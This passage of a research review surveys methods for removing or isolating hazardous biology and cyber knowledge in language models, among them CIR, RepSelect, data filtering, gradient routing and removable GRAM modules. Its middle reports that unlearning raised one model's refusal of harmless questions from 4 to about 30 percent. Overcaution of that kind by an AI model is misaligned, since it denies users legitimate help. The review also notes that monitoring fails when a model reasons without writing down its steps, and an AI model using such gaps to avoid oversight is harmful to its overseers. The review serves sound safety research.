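If unlearning mostly breaks general representations, further training on related text should repair them, because that text uses them too. Sondej and Yang tested this in 50 unlearning runs. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy on WMDP, the proxy test for hazardous knowledge, when its error on harmless text had risen by 0.1 percent. They then continued unlearning and finally retrained the model on other facts from the same field. Retraining usually reversed the forgetting that happened after the 0.1 percent mark, but it never raised accuracy above the level recorded at that mark.

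This might explain why Deeb and Roger, who tolerated losses of up to 5 percent, could recover nearly everything. But Sondej and Yang chose 0.1 percent by trial and error, as the highest limit at which the pattern held, so we have no reason to expect the same limit in other models. Runs that exceed the limit have also gone on for longer, so the damage could accompany fragile forgetting without causing it.

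### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Their remedy, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes what many texts have in common before it calculates any change to the weights. It works on the feed-forward layers, which researchers believe hold most of a model's facts. For each layer, CIR collects the activations that enter it across the texts to be forgotten. It finds their average direction m (scaled to length 1) and their principal components p, the directions along which the activations vary most. It then subtracts both from each activation:

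$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

CIR treats the gradients the same way and multiplies the two remainders to get the update. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, though anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. The method assumes that whatever the texts have in common is irrelevant to any single fact.

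A made-up example shows why this can work. Suppose the activation is (10, 1, 0) for the French fact and (10, 0, 1) for the Spanish one, where the first number stands for everything the two share. An ordinary update built from the French activation changes the layer's response to the French fact by 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 units, and to the Spanish fact by 10 × 10 = 100. If we remove the shared part first, the update is built from (0, 1, 0). It changes the French response by 1 unit and leaves the Spanish response unchanged. This update has to be about a hundred times larger to have the same effect on the French response, but it doesn't change the Spanish response at any size.

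Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 WMDP questions on biology and 165 on cybersecurity. They stopped unlearning as soon as the error on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1 percent. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on others, as Deeb and Roger had done. The drop in accuracy that survived retraining was 80 times as large on biology, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity, as with the best competing method, Circuit Breakers, which pushes activations on harmful text away from their original directions.

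The multiples are so large partly because the competing methods achieved almost no lasting forgetting, and dividing by a number near zero gives a large ratio. CIR also caused 30 times less damage, but mainly because Sondej and Yang limited damage to 0.1 percent for CIR and 3 percent for the other methods. They had tried the other methods at 0.1 percent, but none lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. So the comparison still favours CIR, which produced more forgetting within a much tighter limit. When they raised CIR's limit to 1 percent, it produced little additional lasting forgetting.

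The test was narrow in ways that matter for dangerous capabilities. Sondej and Yang used a collection from which Deeb and Roger had already removed questions that test skills, and kept only questions with short answers. Some of the remaining questions were easy to guess. They estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, for which no good collection of texts exists. The limit on damage was an average over Wikipedia articles, so a serious loss of virology knowledge would barely change it.

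Longer lists of things to unlearn may cause additional problems. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers used a version of NPO to make a model forget five groups of fictitious authors, one after another. Each round also weakened the model's memory of the groups still to be unlearned. Unlearning these partly forgotten groups with the same strength was excessive, and the model lost more of its other abilities than when the researchers unlearned each group separately.

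### A specific part inside a shared representation

CIR's success would mean that a fact can have a part of its own even when most of its representation is shared, which is a position between the composition claim and the dedicated-mechanism claim. Even when two facts overlap as much as Paris and Madrid do, at 84 percent, an engineer may be able to remove one without damaging the other. If the other is damaged, the engineer may only have targeted the large shared part and missed the small specific one.

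However, what counts as specific depends on the texts used for comparison. In a collection about capital cities, "capital" is common and "France" is rare, so CIR would leave "capital" alone and edit the part for France, which the model may also use for its knowledge of French rivers and cooking. In a collection about France, CIR would instead edit the part for "capital". CIR can find what distinguishes a fact from the others in its collection, but other facts may use it too.

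In a follow-up paper, *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) examined the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the WMDP biology texts. The 50 largest components were shared with harmless text, where they accounted for 36 percent of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers translated these components into words, they got broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", along with "the" and "in". The small components were more specific and responded to narrow technical content.

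The large components varied about four times as much on the hazardous texts as on the harmless ones, while the small components varied about 1.3 times as much. A direction for viruses is thus typical of hazardous biology but also used heavily elsewhere, as we would expect if the composition claim is right. The dedicated-mechanism claim is more likely to be right about the narrow content.

RepSelect scales down the large components instead of deleting them, and makes its changes mainly along the small ones. Across three models and five datasets, its reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers, measured after retraining, was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five other methods, which included RMU and NPO. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original. In Llama, the probability of the biology answers was 0.017 after unlearning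 and rose to only 0.033 after retraining.

Sondej and colleagues also tried to remove tendencies, such as flattering the user, which CIR had not been used for. Tendencies are harder for this approach because they may consist of the common representations that it protects. For answers that condone cruelty to animals, the lasting reduction in probability was about 13 percent per token. The researchers point out that this compounds, so a given 50-token answer keeps only about 0.1 percent of its original probability. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and the model could express the same thing in many others.

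Neither method helps with the facts version of the composition claim, since a precise edit leaves the premises in place.

### Where the damage falls

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how much unlearning some Wikipedia passages damages a model's knowledge of others. They sorted passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on those passages, on other passages about the same topic and on the other nine topics. The table shows how much worse Llama-3.1-8B predicted each kind of text after gradient ascent, measured by perplexity, and how it did on a multiple-choice quiz.

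| Test material | Perplexity, as a multiple of its original value | Quiz score before | Quiz score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Damage declined with distance from the target but didn't disappear. Quiz scores for the same topic and for other topics fell by similar amounts, so much of the damage was general. Gradient ascent was run here without a retain set to limit the damage. Two gentler methods produced the same pattern of damage at a much smaller scale, though they also removed less of the target knowledge.

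Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage before unlearning. Their best single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the test set, taken from a separate model that places similar texts close together. This distance uses no information from inside the model undergoing unlearning, so similarity between texts accounts for some of the pattern of damage, whatever parts the model may share between topics.

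Other studies find the same local effect. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), unlearning reduced performance most on the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's own representations, so the researchers trained on those examples more often. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with models retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on similar pictures that the retrained models still classified correctly. The models could therefore learn these neighbours without the forgotten pictures, so the unlearning methods must have caused the loss.

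Well-connected facts can be more or less likely than others to survive unlearning, depending on the method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that facts with many strong connections to other facts were easier for a model to recall before unlearning. They remained somewhat easier to recall after Who's Harry Potter, a method that mostly overrides the model's answers. After a form of gradient ascent, however, the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The researchers suggest that gradient ascent changes the weights behind such a fact once for each related fact in the forget set.

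### A controlled test of entanglement

All these studies used an existing model and varied the data or the unlearning method, so they could not establish whether entanglement, where two fields of knowledge share representations, processing or weights, causes the damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) instead varied the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same.

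The experiment used six language models, each with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up about 3.7 percent of the text. The share of training that used selective gradient masking, a technique that steers what a model learns about one subject into a small set of weights, ranged from none in the first model to all in the sixth. Biology became more separate from everything else as that share grew, according to three measures of the models' final-layer activations. The biggest jump came between 40 and 60 percent.

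Wybitul and colleagues then made every model unlearn biology with three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the error on biology, concentrating on the words the model predicts most confidently, and trains on the retain set at the same time.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values.
- RMU scrambles the activations on biology text.

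The models were compared at the same degree of forgetting, an increase of 0.4 in the error on biology. Damage to other knowledge was measured as the increase in error on other subjects. This was done separately for unrelated subjects and for medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and which none of the methods was designed to protect.

| Method | Cost to unrelated subjects in the most separated models | Cost to subjects close to biology |
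|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence regularisation, the margins of error overlap. With RMU, one of the less separated models did about as well as the most separated ones, and the damage was so small in every model that a fourfold difference matters little in practice.

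The researchers caution that their training may have changed more than entanglement. For example, selective gradient masking also gathers biology knowledge into a few weights, which could make it easier to remove regardless of how separate its representations were. The researchers also measured only forgetting and the damage that came with it, and did not test whether the knowledge would return with further training.

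Even so, this is the most direct evidence that shared structure causes collateral damage, as the weights version of the composition claim predicts. It also limits that claim by showing that subject matter alone doesn't determine how much structure biology shares with other fields, since all six models learned from the same encyclopaedia. Damage in an ordinarily trained model may reflect how that model happened to learn biology.

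### When harmless neighbours survive

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict this. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to forget harmful answers to 100 questions, then tested them on 100 different harmful questions. Its main method, Safe Unlearning, is a version of NPO that also teaches the model to refuse. On the new questions, the success rate of prompts written to get round refusals fell from about 68 percent to less than 1 percent for Llama, and from about 74 percent to less than 2 percent for Mistral.

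Unlearning spread widely to other harmful subjects but seemed to spare harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write 100 harmless questions related to the forgotten material, such as how a city's water supply works. Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97 percent of them, and Mistral to 99 percent.

These results are consistent with the spread of damage from Paris to Madrid if the nearest neighbours of a harmful answer are other harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the model represented harmful answers in a cluster separate from harmless ones, whatever the subject. If damage spreads to the closest representations first, it would reach answers about another crime before harmless answers about the water supply. The researchers also mixed 1,000 harmless conversations into the training, which would have protected ordinary answers.

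Unlearning may have left the models' factual knowledge intact. By "harmful knowledge", Zhang and colleagues mean everything needed to write a harmful answer, including stock phrases such as "Here's a plan". After unlearning, the models rarely began harmful answers with these phrases but still used them freely elsewhere. This resembles the earlier finding, from deleting weights, that chatbots have a mechanism for producing many kinds of harmful answers. A model could lose that mechanism while keeping all its facts about chemistry.

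The figures of 97 and 99 percent could also hide small losses, because the questions tested common knowledge. The researchers leave a systematic study of harmless losses to later work, but they did find that Llama refused more harmless questions after unlearning. On 250 that merely sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 4.0 to 29.6 percent. With Circuit Breakers it rose only to 5.2 percent, so their method was largely responsible for the increase.

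*RA$^2$* (2026) describes a similar weakness on questions close to the forgotten material. A model's general scores can stay almost intact while it fails on harmless questions that mention a name or a citation from the forgotten subject. Real questions often contain such cues, and a test that keeps harmful and harmless subjects apart will miss these failures.

Unlearning failed altogether on some harmful material. Zhang and colleagues found that the failures often involved open-ended requests, such as one for a persuasive article that distorts a historical event. When a model forgets one set of step-by-step instructions, it also gets worse at producing others for the same task, because they share most of their content. But two misleading articles may have no argument in common, and no list of examples could cover every possible article. This fits the view that a capability is hard to remove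 when its ingredients have many substitutes.

### Overlap between unrelated subjects

Damage can also reach knowledge that has no obvious connection to the target. In November 2026, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* tested Llama and Qwen models by making them forget items whose internal representations overlapped with those of protected items. A second language model graded answers about the protected items from 0 to 1. The average score fell by 0.33, compared with 0.05 when the models had to forget the same number of randomly chosen items. One model that could describe Nintendo before unlearning could only repeat the word "known" afterwards.

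The names of the overlapping items shared almost no letter sequences, and their meanings were only moderately similar. The researchers attribute the damage to superposition, the packing of unrelated features into overlapping directions, so the damage alone is not evidence for composition. But the random requests are an imperfect control, because the researchers matched them for size but not for how thoroughly the model forgot the requested items.

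Their defence checks for overlap before unlearning. Afterwards, it retrains the model on the protected items while pushing the representations of the forgotten items away from those of the protected ones. This restored most of the lost knowledge but also partly revived what the model was supposed to forget, especially in Llama, where the score on the forgotten items rose by 0.08 to 0.29.

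## Keeping dangerous knowledge separate during training

Unlearning methods start with a model in which dangerous and harmless knowledge are already mixed. A developer could avoid this by leaving the dangerous texts out of training, or by letting them update only certain weights, which are deleted after training. Both approaches also test the composition claim, because if ordinary biology and ordinary planning were enough for a dangerous capability, a model trained on everything except the dangerous texts would still have it.

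If the capability disappears when the developer leaves the harmful texts out of training, it must have depended on something in them. This is evidence against the composition claim only if the developer left out nothing else. A filter that also removes harmless texts about the same subject may remove the premises the model would have combined, and the capability would then disappear whether or not the composition claim is true.

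### Training without the dangerous texts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To find the text to leave out, they had another model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in the biology forget set of WMDP, the proxy test for hazardous knowledge. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only about 5 percent of that phase.

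O'Brien and colleagues tested their models without the WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with Circuit Breakers, a method that alters activations after training. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

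The filtered models also resisted relearning through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text from the forget set. Safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not improve the filtered models' scores. We would expect this if the filtered models had no dormant knowledge to recover.

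These results rule out a simple version of the composition claim, in which a model trained on the rest of biology already has whatever knowledge the filter removed. They provide less evidence about the more plausible versions. The facts version of the claim applies only to knowledge that follows from other knowledge, but some WMDP questions are about the findings of particular experiments, which nobody could work out from a textbook.

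The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but that only 44 percent of the documents it flagged belonged in that group. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with WMDP, so the test would have missed any loss of ordinary virology.

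### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstracts, the filtered models answered well. Circuit Breakers made this much harder, and combining it with filtering gave better overall protection than either method alone. No combination of defences withstood an attack that trained the model further and then supplied the abstracts with the questions.

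The questions were so easy to answer with the abstract that the test mainly shows that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact, not that a filtered model could combine several documents into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model.

The researchers also trained the filtered models on false biology, hoping to make true biology harder to learn later. This often raised the models' scores. If the false text was written as intended, it can't have taught correct facts, so the researchers suspect it familiarised the models with biological language and helped them guess. Small improvements on WMDP after retraining are therefore weak evidence that hazardous knowledge has returned.

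Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. Models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. If so, the composition claim is more likely to hold for tendencies than for technical facts.

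### Controlling which weights learn

Filtering depends on labels, and anything in a document that the filter misses can spread through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed keeping the dangerous texts in training but controlling where the network stores what it learns from them. A network learns by passing an error signal backwards from its output and adjusting each weight according to the signal that reaches it. Gradient routing multiplies the signal by a mask, which can differ from one text to the next:

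$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

L is the error, v is the output of one part of the network, and the sum covers every part u that uses this output. An α of 1 lets the signal through and an α of 0 blocks it. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training.

Cloud and colleagues tried the method on a network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. When they trained an ordinary version on only half of the digits, its 32 numbers still held enough information to redraw the other half accurately. This is a small, harmless case of composition, presumably possible because digits share lines and curves. They then trained a network on all ten digits, but routed 0 to 4 into the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 into the last 16. A decoder given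 only the last 16 redrew 5 to 9 well, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Whether features learned for some digits were enough to redraw others therefore depended on how the network was trained, as well as on what the digits had in common.

The paper applies the same concern to biology. Much of the knowledge a weapon would require is general biology, so leaving out only texts about weapons might not be enough, while a filter broad enough to work might make the model useless at biology. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities. They expect this to reduce the loss of useful knowledge but not eliminate it.

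Routing can also collect related material that nobody labelled. In one language model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the activations, but that coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once some weights become useful for a subject, the network also uses them for related text. This reduces the errors on that text, so the other weights learn less from it.

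In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed twenty common words related to virology, such as "gene" and "vaccine", to chosen weights. Deleting those weights initially did a lot of damage, raising the model's error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief repair training and an attempt to reteach virology from two documents, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. So the model had lost some virology knowledge, but this became visible only after the repair.

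### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a version that disrupts the network less, called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It blocks the updates to individual weights instead of the signal that passes through the network. With θ_f for the weights set aside for the target subject and θ_r for all the others, the gradient used for a text on that subject is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\nabla_{\theta_f} L,\; 0\right)$$

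The zero means that the other weights learn nothing directly from that text.

| Type of text | Weights that help make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Only those set aside |
| Labelled as general | All except those set aside | All except those set aside |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on general text with the special weights switched off prepares the network to work without them. After training, the engineer sets those weights to zero.

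One test trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove their knowledge of Spanish. One model saw 144 million unlabeled tokens of Spanish, so any of its weights could learn from them. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

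In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any level of error on other subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but the model learned general knowledge about 5 percent more slowly.

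The model trained with the weak filter was better at biology than the one trained with the strict filter, so it must have learned some biology from articles classified as medicine, chemistry or earth science. It was also worse at those neighbouring subjects than the unfiltered model, although it was trained on all the articles about them. This loss can't be a side effect of clumsy unlearning, because nobody edited the model. Biology articles evidently help a model learn chemistry and medicine too. Some of the effect in both directions may come from topics that belong to two subjects but that the classifier filed under only one.

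The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. They used RMU as the comparison, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on the target subject.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

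By this measure, SGTM worked almost as well as never teaching the model the subject. Part of the SGTM model's resistance may come from its being slightly weaker overall, since its recovery eventually matched that of a weak-filter model whose training was stopped early to give it the same general error. Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM to build the six models in their entanglement experiment.

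### Removable modules

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended this approach to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They developed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), at the company AE Studio with Anthropic. They aim to train one model that a developer can serve with its virology knowledge switched on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

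1. Before training, the engineer adds small groups of neurons, or modules, to every feed-forward layer, with one module for each sensitive subject. The original layer becomes the core.
2. When the model reads general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module takes part and learns too, so that the core works with or without modules.
3. When the model reads text on a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text. The core learns only some of the time, at a rate the engineer chooses.
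4. After training, the engineer deletes the modules for unwanted subjects, or keeps them and switches them on only for certain users.

The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where E₁ is the core, the other E's are modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

The third step involves a trade-off between learning and deletion. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the core learned from sensitive text, from never to always. As they increased it, the model got better at general stories and at topics it was supposed to keep, but it also retained much more of the topics they later deleted. Sharing weights helped the model learn here, which is one reason ordinary training might produce entangled knowledge.

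### The compute ratio

To compare models of different sizes, Roland and colleagues convert prediction error into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its error on each subject falls. The compute ratio of another model M on data D is

$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{baseline}}, D)\big)}$$

Here ℓ is a model's final error, and L⁻¹ gives the training step at which the ordinary model reached that error. If the ordinary model trained for 1,000 steps and reached M's final error at step 600, the ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects to keep and 0 for subjects to remove.

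In practice, removed subjects stay far above 0. Roland and colleagues set aside four of the 48 topics in the children's stories. The table gives average compute ratios for a model with 26 million weights. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions on the forget set. LoRA here means training a filtered model first, then adding a small set of extra weights for each topic.

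| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even filtered models that never saw a topic predicted stories about it as well as the ordinary model did after 78 percent of its training. They had learned most of what they needed, such as grammar and the usual structure of a children's story, from other topics. One test story began with a strange whirring noise outside a boy's house. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots in the fields when it was off. A filtered model also wrote about a robot. Both models still told a coherent story, replacing the missing idea with the nearest one they knew.

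### Four dual-use subjects

In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the total, for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general data included papers in the same format as those on the sensitive subjects, so that unfamiliarity with the format couldn't be mistaken for a loss of virology knowledge.

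GRAM was about as good as filtering at keeping and removing knowledge of a subject, and it performed close to the ordinary model on general text. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, each trained on general data plus at most one subject. GRAM produced all five from a single run, even though its core had learned from about half of the text on sensitive subjects. LoRA performed about as well as GRAM in this test.

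The researchers then retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. Retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues call this a test against a limited adversary, and expect even filtered models to recover partially with much more data or computing power.

GRAM did better than filtering and LoRA when the researchers removed half of the labels. In this test of a model with 400 million weights, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the whole model learned from sensitive text that had no label. GRAM let every module learn from unlabelled text, and Roland and colleagues suspect that absorption directed most of the sensitive knowledge to the right module.

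Errors on individual words suggest what the modules hold. In a sentence about nuclear physics, deleting the module raised the error mainly on specialised words such as "fission" and "scission", and hardly at all on ordinary vocabulary and grammar. Roland and colleagues picked the sentences as illustrations, but the pattern fits a view between the composition claim and the dedicated-mechanism claim, in which a subject has its own parts in the model but also depends heavily on shared ones.

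*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method, which stores particular knowledge in removable parts called sinks. After the researchers switched off the sink for Harry Potter, the model's results on 200 questions matched those of a model retrained without the books. Given the opening words of the first novel, the model with the sink off wrote a coherent passage about a city council instead of Hogwarts.

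### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more training data for larger models. They focused on versions that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but stayed close to them on general text and virology.

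The researchers suggest that most of what a small model learns about any subject is general language, which it can also learn from other texts. A large model has already learned this, so more of its further improvement comes from details found only in the specialised texts. If so, the composition claim is less true of detailed knowledge in large models than small experiments might suggest.

However, the comparison is always with an ordinary model of the same size. In a post about the work, Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The widening gap could reassure a developer who wants a model to be less capable than an unrestricted version. If the aim is to keep the model below a fixed level of danger, the absolute improvement matters more, and training only on text about other subjects might eventually bring a model to that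 level.

The retraining test also became easier to withstand as the models grew. Each model was retrained on the same half a million tokens per subject, but the original training text on each subject increased from about 2.4 million tokens for the smallest model to about 250 million for the largest. The retraining text therefore equaled roughly 22 percent of the original text for the smallest model and 0.2 percent for the largest. The results at 2 billion and 5 billion weights also come from single runs, and at 5 billion a change in the training procedure made GRAM's result on virology look unusually good.

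### Combining modules

Roland and colleagues never trained GRAM with all its modules on at once, yet the modules worked well together. With all four on, the 800-million-weight model predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on. With LoRA, using all the additions together made results worse on every subject. Because GRAM's four modules can be combined, one training run gives 16 usable versions of the model.

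Storing knowledge in separate modules is useful for controlling access, but it doesn't prevent composition. If a user has access to two modules, the model might combine their knowledge into an ability that neither provides alone. The experiments didn't test this, because they measured how well the model predicted text on each subject, not how well it did tasks that require several subjects. A developer would have to consider which combinations of modules to allow, as well as which individual modules.

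Measuring text prediction also doesn't settle the main question, which is what a model can do in practice. A model that is worse at predicting virology papers has probably lost some technical knowledge, but it might still complete a task another way. Shilov and colleagues likewise relied on prediction error, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which summarises the GRAM research, acknowledges this limit and adds that some capabilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly".

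Anthropic had not used GRAM in any of its production models when the research came out, and said it was unsure whether it ever would. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation.

### Rederiving withheld knowledge

When Roland and colleagues posted their GRAM work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether the method would still be useful once models could rederive the missing knowledge. A reply argued that it would, because a model that has to work out virology from supplied documents needs more computing power than one that already knows it, and a company running the model can monitor the documents and intervene. Monitoring doesn't help once someone has downloaded the weights, and it is less effective if the model reasons without writing down its steps.

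Recent experiments suggest that filtering can delay a capability without preventing it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for individual skills from models of chess, the board game Othello, molecular notation, nested brackets and web text. One chess model received no explicit training in how to respond to check, yet it ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had received it. The composition claim predicts this result, because the model had learned most of what it needed from the rest of the game.

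When Marosi and Antal then trained their models on the withheld data, the models learned the missing skill from a small fraction of the data that an untrained model would have needed. This fraction shrank as the models improved at everything else. The models took much longer to learn a control rule of equal difficulty, so they weren't just fast learners in general. A model with 7 billion weights regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

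The finding also complicates relearning tests, because these models quickly learned skills they had never been trained on. A control model that never had the capability must therefore be as advanced as the unlearned model in every other respect. Comparing the unlearned model with an untrained one would make leftover knowledge seem more common than it is.

This result does not necessarily contradict GRAM's scaling experiment, in which larger models recovered less of a removed subject, because the two studies measured different things. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small amount of retraining and compared it with an ordinary model of the same size, which had seen more text on the subject the larger it was. Marosi and Antal measured how much data a model needed to learn a skill, compared with training from scratch. A larger model could learn the basics of a subject from less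 text than a smaller one and still be further behind the ordinary model of its size.

How much a model can rederive probably depends on the subject. The right response to check follows from the rules and aims of chess, which a model can learn from other positions, but the result of a laboratory experiment may not follow from anything else in the training data. The Wikipedia models fall between these cases. The encyclopaedia contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million to catch up with the unfiltered one. Training on other subjects had reduced the amount of biology they needed, but they still needed more than half as much as the encyclopaedia contained.

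*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested rederivation more directly. The researchers made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, and asked them to solve problems that call for those algorithms. Without hints, there were 9 that no model recovered, and the models were less likely to recover the harder algorithms. They still did well on other programming and mathematics problems, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the failures. With more detailed hints, the models recovered many of the missing algorithms.

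Some of the successes may not be true reinventions, because unlearning might have left traces of the algorithm. The failures also come from only three models, and newer ones may do better. But the effect of the hints suggests that many of the necessary parts were still there and that the difficulty was finding the right way to combine them. Someone who already knows the outline of a solution could therefore get much more from a filtered model than someone who doesn't know where to start.
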